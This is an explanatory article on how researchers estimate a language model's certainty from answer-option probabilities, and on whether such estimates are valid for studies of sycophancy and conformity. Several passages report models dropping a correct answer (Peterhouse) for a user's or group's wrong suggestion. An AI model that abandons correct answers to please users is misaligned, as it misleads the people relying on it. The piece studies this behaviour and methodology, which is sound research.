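# Estimating a language model's certainty from answer-option probabilities, and whether the estimate is valid

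## Why do studies of sycophancy and conformity measure a model's certainty?

A large language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it gives each option, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Many researchers treat the result as a measure of the model's certainty. Those who study sycophancy and conformity try to explain why models drop an answer when a user or a group disagrees, and they use this measure to sort the cases in which a model gave way.

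Suppose a model is asked which Cambridge college is the oldest, and it correctly picks option B, Peterhouse. When the user replies that they believe the answer is D, King's College, and asks for a final decision, the model switches to D.

The model may have switched from B to D out of deference, because training left it with a tendency to side with users whatever they propose. It may also have been unsure. If D had seemed almost as likely as B from the start, a small push could have been enough, perhaps even a bare request to think again. Or the model may have responded reasonably to new evidence, since the user might know Cambridge well and people's sincere assertions are some evidence of what is true. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, a change it would not count as sycophancy. More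 than one of these explanations can be true at once, and an observer cannot choose between them from the transcript alone, because it would show the same switch in every case. Researchers therefore measure the model's certainty before the user objects, hoping to separate the cases of doubt from the rest.

### From next tokens to answer options

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program that runs the model picks either the most likely token or a random one in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. So every token in the vocabulary already has a probability before the program picks the first token of a reply.

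An open question spreads the next-token probabilities over many wordings, since a reply could begin with "Peterhouse", "The oldest" or "It's". Multiple choice removes most of this variety. If the prompt lists four options and asks for one letter, most of the probability for the next token usually falls on A, B, C and D, and researchers can ignore the rest. The model in the example might give B 0.70, D 0.20, A 0.06 and C 0.04, which are its option probabilities. Some companies don't let outsiders see these numbers, but researchers can estimate them by repeated sampling. If they ask the question 100 times without altering the distribution, about 70 of the replies should be B.

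In these studies, certainty means how concentrated the option probabilities are on one answer. A model that puts 0.97 on B and a model that puts 0.45 on B and 0.40 on D both print "B", but we might expect the second model's answer to be easier to change. Certainty in this sense describes the output and leaves open whether anything in the model amounts to a belief about the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

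Part of what would make such a figure worth calling certainty is some connection with being right. Researchers check for two different connections.

Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives its chosen answers matches the rate at which those answers are correct. For example, a model might give its chosen option a probability of about 0.80 on each of 100 questions. It is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of those answers are right, and overconfident by about 20 percentage points if only 60 are.

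Discrimination is how well the certainty estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones. For example, if two right answers have estimates of 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong answers have estimates of 0.80 and 0.40, there are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs, all except 0.70 against 0.80. This share, 0.75, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

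A model can be well calibrated but rank its answers badly, or the reverse. If it gives every answer 0.75 and gets three quarters of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same figure. Halving all the figures in the four-answer example changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. A study of conformity needs only a good ranking to sort questions into certain and uncertain, but it also needs good calibration to say that a model "was 95% sure" when it gave way. A score that ranks right answers above wrong ones well may still be poor at ranking the answers that will survive a challenge above those that won't, and vice versa.

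### What the two words mean

Conformity means changing an answer towards one that a user or group has suggested. The usual measure is the switch rate, the share of cases in which a model drops its first answer for the suggested one. The safest definition leaves out the cause of the change, but some definitions include it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard psychological definition on which the change must result from "real or imagined group pressure". In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) had already objected to using the word as an explanation. He called this a "restatement, in the guise of an explanation", because it only describes again what the observer saw happen.

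The word "sycophancy" also implies criticism, because it means undue deference to a user's stated view. Researchers disagree about what makes deference undue. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. They note that dictionaries tie the word to insincere praise of the powerful out of self-interest, whereas recent work on AI has mostly dropped the motive because researchers can't directly observe intent in most experiments. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of model behaviour. While 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they differed a great deal over which behaviours count as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The experts gave the highest sycophancy rating to moving from a correct to an incorrect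 position after a user pushes back, so the Peterhouse case is about as widely accepted an example as the field has.

Definitions differ even for that case. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, say that factual sycophancy is usually seen as an attempt to win the user's approval, and argue that this view puts too much weight on the user. Botas and colleagues define sycophancy without mentioning approval. They call a model sycophantic when its expressed support for a claim follows the user's stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, define it as how much more a model shifts when an opinion is the user's than when it is a third party's. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) keeps the older definition, behaviour aimed at human approval, and objects that most tests of it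 involve no humans.

Under any of these definitions, the rate at which a model switches answers is not enough evidence by itself, so researchers also measure other things, including certainty. Some use certainty to filter questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) includes only questions whose answer the model demonstrably knows under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance or uncertainty is not counted as sycophancy.

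Certainty can also affect comparisons between models. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78% of the time), but it also adopted the same suggestions less often when a more credible source made them (27% versus 98%). Opus 5 was therefore less likely to adopt suggestions in general, so its lower rate with users doesn't necessarily mean it is less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a gap could come from differences in certainty, because a model that gives its first answer a higher probability might change its answer less often in response to contrary claims from any source.

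### What the studies borrow from psychology

The experimental design goes back to Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which seven to nine college students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one of them were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People judging alone get such comparisons wrong less than 1% of the time. Under pressure, the 123 subjects accepted the majority's error in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Most tests of sycophancy set a single user against the model, so they correspond to the one-opponent condition, in which Asch's subjects rarely gave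 in.

Asch then interviewed the subjects and found that people who behaved the same way had different reasons. Some who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Still others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and wanted to hide it. Some who held out had come to think the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw. So a person's answer and private judgement can each change without the other changing.

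In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard named two kinds of social influence. Normative influence leads a person to conform to others' positive expectations, to win approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". They wrote that the two usually occur together, but that a person can voice agreement without believing it, and can take an opponent's statement as evidence without wanting to agree with him.

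Deutsch and Gerard's experiment varied the social pressure while keeping the false answers the same. Each of 101 students made two series of 18 judgements. Subjects who sat face to face with the experimenter's accomplices, and had not committed to an answer beforehand, made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. When partitions hid the participants from each other and they answered by pressing buttons, the average was 5.92. It rose to 12.47 when subjects in the same anonymous set-up were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Anonymity removed only a modest part of the effect, and anonymous subjects still made more errors than people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining excess to informational influence. They compared it to seeing a trusted measuring instrument give a reading that conflicts with what one sees, which is a reason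 to look again and has little to do with approval.

In one of the experiment's two series, the lines were out of sight by the time anyone answered, and subjects made slightly more of the majority's errors, an average of 2.60 against 2.20 in the other series. This bears on the study's fifth hypothesis, that people who are less certain of their own judgement are more susceptible to both normative and informational influence. A person who is unsure of an answer has less reason to resist the evidence of other people's answers and, being less committed to their own, less reason to resist the wish to fit in. Some later work on language models matches each kind of influence to a level of certainty. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, likens giving way under certainty to normative influence and giving way under uncertainty to informational influence. The original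 hypothesis does not support this pairing, because it links uncertainty to both kinds of influence.

### The same experiments with language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, gave a model the role of the real subject in Asch's experiment. The prompt included dialogue in which the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. In one example, the majority answered King's College to the Cambridge question. When the participants gave different wrong answers, adding more of them reduced the tested model's accuracy only a little, so the effect came from unanimity rather than the dialogue format. Zhu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence by the log-probability of its original answer, and reported that models were more likely to conform when their confidence was low.

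Researchers can't take a model's account of its own motives at face value, so they have varied the social setting instead, as Deutsch and Gerard did. Bito and colleagues had six models vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. The prompt assigned the model a preference and said that other participants favoured the other fruit. Four of the six models conformed more when the prompt said that votes would carry names than when it said they were anonymous. Saying that the vote would affect later evaluation raised conformity in five, and so did saying that the others had seen the room and its lighting, which is a reason to defer to them that is unrelated to approval.

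Factual questions have given a different result. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This is evidence against approval-seeking, although both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. The findings need not conflict, because a model voting on fruit has little to respond to besides the social setting, while on a factual question the user's claim can also be evidence. In the same work, an answer presented as a lookup tool's output swayed models far more often than the user's own opinion did, as one would expect from Deutsch and Gerard's example of the measuring instrument.

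*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tried to separate the influences by calculating how much weight models gave each source of information. Nine models had to decide medical, legal and investment cases from one private clue and the decisions of up to three advisers, with the accuracy of each source stated in the prompt. An ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. When the stated accuracy was only 55%, the models gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81, and the paper calls this excess "normative-like". The weights alone don't justify that label, because relying too heavily on other people's judgements is a mistake about evidence and may have no connection with approval. The prompt also stated the uncertainty in this experiment, whereas studies that use option probabilities look for uncertainty in the model's own output.

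Those studies depend on two claims. The first is that option probabilities measure a model's uncertainty, so that 0.70 on Peterhouse reflects something about the model's grasp of the question as well as its habits in choosing letters. The second is that sorting answers into certain and uncertain by these probabilities shows why a model changed its answer. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not be enough to explain the change. A model with 0.97 on B could be right to switch if the user had good evidence for D, and a model split almost evenly between B and D could still switch to D only because the user suggested it.

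## How is certainty computed from answer options?

Researchers can compute option probabilities from the scores a model assigns to the option letters, from the probability of each option's full text, or by counting the model's answers over many runs. These methods can give different probabilities for the same model and question. Changing the settings a researcher chooses can also turn a "certain" answer into an "uncertain" one for the same model.

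### Reading the scores of the option letters

The quickest procedure uses only the step of the output at which the model picks a letter. The researcher has to know in advance where that step will come, so the prompt usually specifies the form of the reply. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for the latitude of places such as Ban Pa Sak, with the options a) 16.8 and b) 25.3. The prompt warned that any reply not in the form "My answer is:a" or "My answer is:b" would be scored as wrong. The researchers then read the logits of "a" and "b" at the token that follows "My answer is:". Reading the logits adds nothing to the conversation, so they could measure a model's confidence and then ask the question again without the model having any record of its first answer, which a human subject would remember.

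The formula that turns the logits into probabilities is called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Here xᵢ is the logit of option i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the options. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a model assigns the options in the Cambridge question logits of 4 for B (Peterhouse), 2 for D (King's College), 1 for A and 0 for C. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 65.7. B's probability is 54.6 divided by 65.7, or 0.83.

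The sum covers only the four letters, so the calculation ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If the exponentials of all the other tokens add up to 7.3, the letters hold 90% of the total probability and B has 0.75 of the whole. If they add up to 591, the letters hold only 10% and B has 0.08. B's option probability is 0.83 in both cases. The rescaled figure alone can't show whether the model was likely to answer with a letter, so the letters' combined probability is worth reporting too.

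Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 104, 102, 101 and 100 would give the same four probabilities. Researchers who can't see the logits can therefore use log-probabilities, which companies usually share if they share any scores. At a temperature of 1, log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant, so softmax over them gives the same result.

### Summarising the probabilities in one number

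Most studies then reduce the option probabilities to a single measure of certainty. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest option probabilities, the usual choices are:

- Top probability = p₁
- Margin = p₁ − p₂
- Entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The Cambridge example gives these figures at two temperatures:

| Temperature | B | D | A | C | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
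| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.60 |

The top probability is the easiest to interpret, but it doesn't show how the remainder is spread over the other options. The margin shows how close the second most likely option is, but not how likely the others are. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the options. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, H, gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.8 in the first row of the table and 3.0 in the second. The maximum entropy depends on the number of options (2 bits for four options, 3.3 for ten), so raw entropies from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable.

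These measures can disagree about which of two answers is less certain. Suppose a model's top probability is 0.58 on each of two questions. On the first, the remaining 0.42 all goes to one other option, and on the second it is split evenly among three. The margin is 0.16 on the first question and 0.44 on the second, so the model is less certain on the first by that measure. The entropy is 0.98 bits on the first and 1.65 bits on the second, so by entropy the model is less certain on the second.

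All three measures also leave out how likely the model found the answer that the user goes on to suggest, which is important in a study of conformity. In the example, D (King's College) started with a probability of 0.11 and C with 0.02. A user who suggests D therefore has to shift the model's probabilities less than one who suggests C, but the entropy is 0.86 bits in both cases. Researchers who have the full set of option probabilities can look up the probability of the suggested option.

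### How temperature changes the classification

Temperature can't change the order of the options within a question. At temperature T, the odds of B over D are exp(2/T), which is 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2. The odds get closer to even as the temperature rises but never reach it.

Changing the temperature can, however, change which answers pass a fixed threshold. If a study counts an answer as certain when its top probability is at least 0.8, Peterhouse is a certain answer at a temperature of 1 and an uncertain one at 2. Even a temperature of 1.1 makes it uncertain, because the top probability falls to 0.797. The logits are the same at every temperature, so a claim that a model was certain means little unless the study also gives the temperature.

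Ranking questions from most to least certain, instead of using a threshold, reliably avoids the problem only when there are two options. The top probability then depends on a single gap between logits, and a larger gap gives a higher probability at every temperature. With more options, the ranking can change with temperature. For example, a second question might have logits of 4 and 2.5 for its leading options and −10 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, its top probability is 0.82, just below the Cambridge question's 0.83. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.68, well above the Cambridge question's 0.58. The higher temperature gives the Cambridge question's weaker options a larger share of the probability, while the second question's last two options are too far behind to gain much.

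The temperature used to compute certainty can also differ from the one used to sample the model's answers. Kumaran and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, but for the model Gemma 3 12B they computed confidence at 3.3, a value they had fitted to make confidence match accuracy. If "a" leads "b" by four logits, the model picks "a" 98% of the time, but its computed confidence in "a" is only 0.77. That 0.77 estimates how often such answers are right, not how close the model came to choosing "b".

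### Scoring the full text of each option

A researcher can also leave out the letters and ask how probable the model finds the words "Peterhouse" or "King's College" as an answer to the question. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, set out the standard calculation. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

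log p(text) = Σₜ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

Suppose the summed log-probabilities are −2 for Peterhouse, −4 for King's College, −5 for option A and −6 for option C. They differ by the same amounts as the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, so softmax at a temperature of 1 again gives Peterhouse 0.83. This time the calculation discards much more probability, because the four texts together have a probability of only 0.16. The remaining 0.84 belongs to every other wording the model might have used.

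Summing log-probabilities tends to give long options lower scores, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. If King's College takes three tokens and each of the other options takes two, the scores become −1 for Peterhouse, −1.33 for King's College, and −2.5 and −3 for the other two. Softmax over these scores gives Peterhouse only 0.48 and King's College 0.35. Dividing by length works like using a different temperature for each option, so it can change their order. For example, an option with a sum of −4 over five tokens would score −0.8 and rank above Peterhouse.

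It isn't obvious whether the sum or the average is better. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well each separates right answers from wrong ones on open questions, scoring each model's own most likely answer. The sum did better for four of the five models on both TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SciQ (science questions). The choice hardly mattered for Gemma-2B on SciQ, where the AUROC was 0.728 with the sum and 0.719 with the average. For Falcon-11B on the same questions, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.573, where 0.5 is chance. These results may not carry over to multiple-choice options, which the researcher writes rather than the model. But they show that averaging can change the score a lot, and papers may mention it only in passing.

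Guo and colleagues argue against log-probabilities in general because prompt length, output length and syntax can skew them. This is a good objection to scoring full texts, but a weaker one to reading the probability of a single answer letter after a fixed prefix, where every option is one token long.

### Counting repeated answers

Guo and colleagues used repeated sampling instead, with k replies to each question:

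p̂(a) = (number of replies choosing a) / k

They used 100 replies per question at a temperature of 1 and computed the entropy from these shares, which carry some sampling error.

With enough replies, each option's share of the replies converges on its probability from the logits, but only if the prompt is identical each time, the program samples at the temperature used in the softmax, and every token remains available for selection. The researcher also has to leave out replies that choose no option, just as softmax over the letters leaves out all other tokens.

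The model must also choose its letter straight away. If it reasons first, the letter's probability depends on that reasoning, while the shares from repeated sampling average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have followed. Suppose the reasoning leads to B in 83 runs out of 100 and to D in 17, and at the end of each run the model gives the letter it has reached a probability of 0.99. The probability computed from the logits after a single run will be 0.99 for that run's letter, but B's share under repeated sampling will be about 0.82.

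A model's token probability for an answer doesn't always match how often it gives that answer. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked a DeepSeek model to roll a six-sided die. It answered "4" in all five runs, but the mean token probability they report is only about 0.3. If each run had a 0.3 chance of producing a 4, all five would do so only about once in 400 sets of five runs. A sampling setting on the provider's side could explain the gap, or the reported probability could belong to a token other than the number.

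One such setting is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the program picks one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the program rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

If the letters in the Cambridge example hold nearly all the probability, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only B and D, which together have 0.94. B's share of the replies rises from 0.83 to 0.88, A and C never appear, and the entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.53 bits. Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps only B, because B's probability already exceeds 0.8. Every reply is then B, and the entropy is zero however many replies the researcher collects.

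Guo and colleagues count a model as absolutely certain when the entropy H is 0. Softmax never produces that value from ordinary logits, because it gives every option some probability. An entropy of exactly zero can therefore come only from a limited number of replies or from truncation. It shows only that no other answers turned up, not that the model gave them no probability. Raising the temperature in a later calculation won't recover those answers, because an option with a share of zero stays at zero.

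### Which commercial models still give log-probabilities

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda et al., 2025) distinguishes open-box methods, which use logits, from closed-box methods, which need only a model's outputs. Many of the newest commercial models allow only closed-box methods.

Access was easier in 2025, when Toney-Wails and Wails could get the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step from both OpenAI and DeepSeek. They assigned the remaining probability to a single token called "other", and noted that this makes the entropy slightly too low, because it counts many tokens as one. Four option letters will usually be among the top 20, so the limit has little effect on a multiple-choice test. Scoring full texts was harder, because the companies gave log-probabilities only along the sequence the model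 had produced.

OpenAI has since narrowed access to log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values of temperature and top-p. According to OpenAI's guide to the model family, *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove all three settings from their requests unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it replies, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, from 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

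A model that returns log-probabilities may not return enough of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when users requested two or more candidates, although according to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20. With only the chosen token's log-probability, a researcher can tell how likely the model's answer was but can't compute a margin or an entropy.

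Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to running software written for OpenAI's interface on Claude models. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1 and top-p values other than 0.99, and it lowers temperatures above 1 to 1. A top-p of 0.99 removes no options from the Cambridge example, because the three most likely options add up to only 0.985 and the fourth is needed to reach 0.99. But if a Claude model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 or more, sampling will never return any other answer.

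The evidence for Google's models comes from users of its developer forum. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message from Google's service saying that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support log-probabilities. The user who posted the message had been getting them until that day. Neither report covers Gemini 4.

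A study that includes GPT-6 Astra or a recent Claude model therefore has to rely on sampling, which requires far more replies than reading the logits does. Guo and colleagues cut the number of replies per question from 100 to 50 for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model they tested, and used just 300 questions from each of their four sets. This still required 60,000 replies before any user pushback, whereas log-probabilities would have required 1,200. Researchers can reduce the amount of sampling by reading logits from open models and sampling only the commercial ones, but the same cut-off may then mean different things for different models. They can check for this by running both procedures on an open model, with the commercial model's sampling settings, and comparing which answers each procedure classifies as certain.

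## Do option probabilities match the answer the model actually gives?

An option probability usually describes only one token of the reply a user sees. It can differ from the model's actual answer when the reply doesn't begin with an option letter, when the model favours a particular letter or position in the list, or when it reasons before answering. Scoring the full text of each option avoids relying on letters, but it can underestimate the probability of an answer that has several wordings.

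### Replies that don't begin with the answer

Suppose a model would answer the Cambridge question with "The oldest college is Peterhouse." Its most probable first token is "The", so the rescaled probabilities of A to D describe replies the model was unlikely to write. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call this misalignment in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They call it misinterpretation when the first token is a valid option letter but doesn't name an option. For example, the first token of "A possible answer could be C" is an article, but a researcher who reads only that token would record the answer as A.

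The concern goes back to *My Answer is C* (2024), in which Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option chosen in the full reply. They tested six models trained to follow instructions (three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B). On 414 opinion survey questions, the two answers differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic and professional subjects, they differed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2, 13.2% for the largest, and between 9.0% and 15.1% for the Mistral and Mixtral models.

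Refusals caused much of the mismatch on the survey questions, where the smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to about half the time. It also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, although its letter probabilities still favored one option on each. But a considerable part of the mismatch was unrelated to refusals. Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but showing it a sample reply could increase it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

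A mismatch between the option probabilities and the written answer can also make a model look more erratic than it is. In a follow-up study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options repeatedly and measured how much the chosen content varied. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits when they used the letter probabilities and 0.68 bits when they used the text. For Mistral 7B, which usually began its answer with a letter, it was 0.52 bits with either method. The mismatch arose partly because Llama 2 began its answers with a space and Gemma 7B with "Answer:", but reading the letter probabilities after these openings helped only slightly.

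Prefilling deals with the problem. The researcher starts the model's reply with a few words, such as "my answer is:", and the model continues as if it had written them. The fixed opening that Kumaran and colleagues required has the same purpose. Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight open models and 14 sets of questions. It raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was an option letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so even a prefilled reply may not continue with a letter.

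Letter probabilities can be informative even when the model was about to write something else. Without prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable letter was right on 63.1% of MMLU questions, although the model would rarely have started its answer with a letter. Prefilling raised this accuracy to 68.4%. Gemma 2 9B's most probable letter was right on only 33.9% of questions without prefilling, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and on 72.1% with it. A prompt asking for just the letter worked almost as well for Gemma 2 (70.2%) but barely helped Llama (63.7%). Prefilling also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU from about 0.21 to 0.13. That is still a sizeable error in any estimate of how sure the model was.

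### Letters and positions that attract the choice

The letter a model chooses can reveal little about how it judges the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Phi-3-mini, answering a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. With heat as option A, the model correctly chose A. When the options were rotated so that A became electrical, solar and light in turn, the model still chose A every time. Heat received probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in those three orders, while the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Testing only the original order would have made the model appear to know the answer.

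A model that favours option A could be responding to the letter or to its position as the first option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct option through all four positions on 400 legal questions, with three models choosing from the options alone. The bias depended mainly on position and less on the letter, so relabelling the options 1 to 4 would probably not remove it.

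The usual remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities by content. Suppose that in the Cambridge question, option A is Clare College and option C is Trinity College, and that a researcher also asks the question with the list reversed:

| College | Letter, first order | Probability | Letter, reversed order | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterhouse | B | 0.83 | C | 0.40 | 0.615 |
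| King's | D | 0.11 | A | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Clare | A | 0.04 | D | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Trinity | C | 0.02 | B | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The top letter changes from B to A. It would have changed from B to C if the model had still favoured Peterhouse. After averaging the two orders, Peterhouse is still the most probable answer, but its probability has fallen from 0.83 to 0.615, so the answer now counts as uncertain under a cut-off of 0.8. The entropy, computed from the rounded figures in the table, rises from 0.87 bits in the first order to about 1.24 bits. A little under 0.2 bits of this total comes from disagreement between the two orders, and the rest comes from uncertainty within each order.

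Averaging can also select an answer that the model never chose. In the three rotated versions of the radiator question, heat was never the most probable option, but its probability averages 0.40 and no other option averages more than 0.23.

Current models' answers still depend on the order of the options. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, studied models that answer in one step without reasoning. Averaged over five test sets, shuffling the options once changed 22.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, 14.4% from Gemma 4 12B and 13.2% from GPT-6 Luna. Averaging over rotations of the list roughly halved these figures, to 11.6%, 7.1% and 6.6%. Some dependence remains because rotations cover only some of the possible orders, and the starting order determines which ones. A four-option question has 24 orders, so a researcher can average over all of them and remove the dependence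 completely.

Huang and colleagues also found that the usual measure of certainty, the probability of the top letter, can be high even when the answer depends on the order of the options. They had Qwen3-8B judge each option separately as right or wrong, which gives a measure of certainty that the order can't affect. On questions with 20 options, shuffling them changed more than a third of the answers when this measure was below 0.8 for the leading option, but only 7% when it was at least 0.999. The average probability of the top letter in the ordinary list was still 0.93 in the first group, compared with 0.995 in the second. A cut-off of 0.9 on this probability would therefore class many order-dependent answers as certain.

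The letter probabilities may still rank questions well. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that a small gap between the two most probable letters in the original order predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This is compatible with the result for Qwen3-8B, since probabilities that are all too high can still be in roughly the right order.

Ok and colleagues also compared two ways of correcting the bias. Dividing out a model's average preference for each letter made it choose the letters more evenly, but almost as many answers still changed when the options were reordered. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of these changes. It raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation.

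Some evidence suggests that option order matters less for strong reasoning models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on performance. But the best of them, GPT-5, answered 98.8% of the larger set of questions correctly, which leaves little room for an effect. If a model's answer to a question depends on the order, it must be wrong in at least one of the five rotations of the options, so if GPT-5 kept its 98.8% across all rotations, at most 6% of its answers could depend on the order. The result is weaker evidence about questions that a model finds hard, which a study of conformity would class as uncertain.

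### Answers with more than one wording

Scoring the full text of the options avoids any preference for particular letters, but the probability of one answer is then split among its different wordings, a problem called surface-form competition. Suppose a model asked for the oldest Cambridge college would reply "Peterhouse" with probability 0.20, "King's College" with 0.12, "King's" with 0.10 and "King's College, Cambridge" with 0.08. King's has a total of 0.30, but if the option reads "King's College", only 0.12 is counted. Rescaling over the two options then gives Peterhouse 0.63. Counting all the wordings would give Peterhouse 0.40 and King's 0.60, which changes both the estimated certainty and the answer the model appears to prefer.

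Letters avoid most of this problem because the prompt fixes a short name for each option. But "B" and "B" with a space before it can be different tokens, so a researcher who counts only one of them may miss some of the option's probability.

A more thorough solution is to let the model answer freely and group the replies by meaning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) withholds the options and has a second model judge whether each reply matches the reference answer. These judgements agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The paper uses matching to grade answers, but the same method could count the three wordings of King's as one answer. The resulting figure would be for a different task, however, because a model that hasn't seen the list can name a college that isn't on it.

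### Before and after reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, first-token probabilities are even less informative about the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma 4 31B was nearly certain about how to begin its reply, with almost all its probability on one opening token, but its replies were right about as often when the researchers made it open with a different one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise warns that first-token confidence, rescaled or not, doesn't measure the probability of the answer line that such a model eventually writes.

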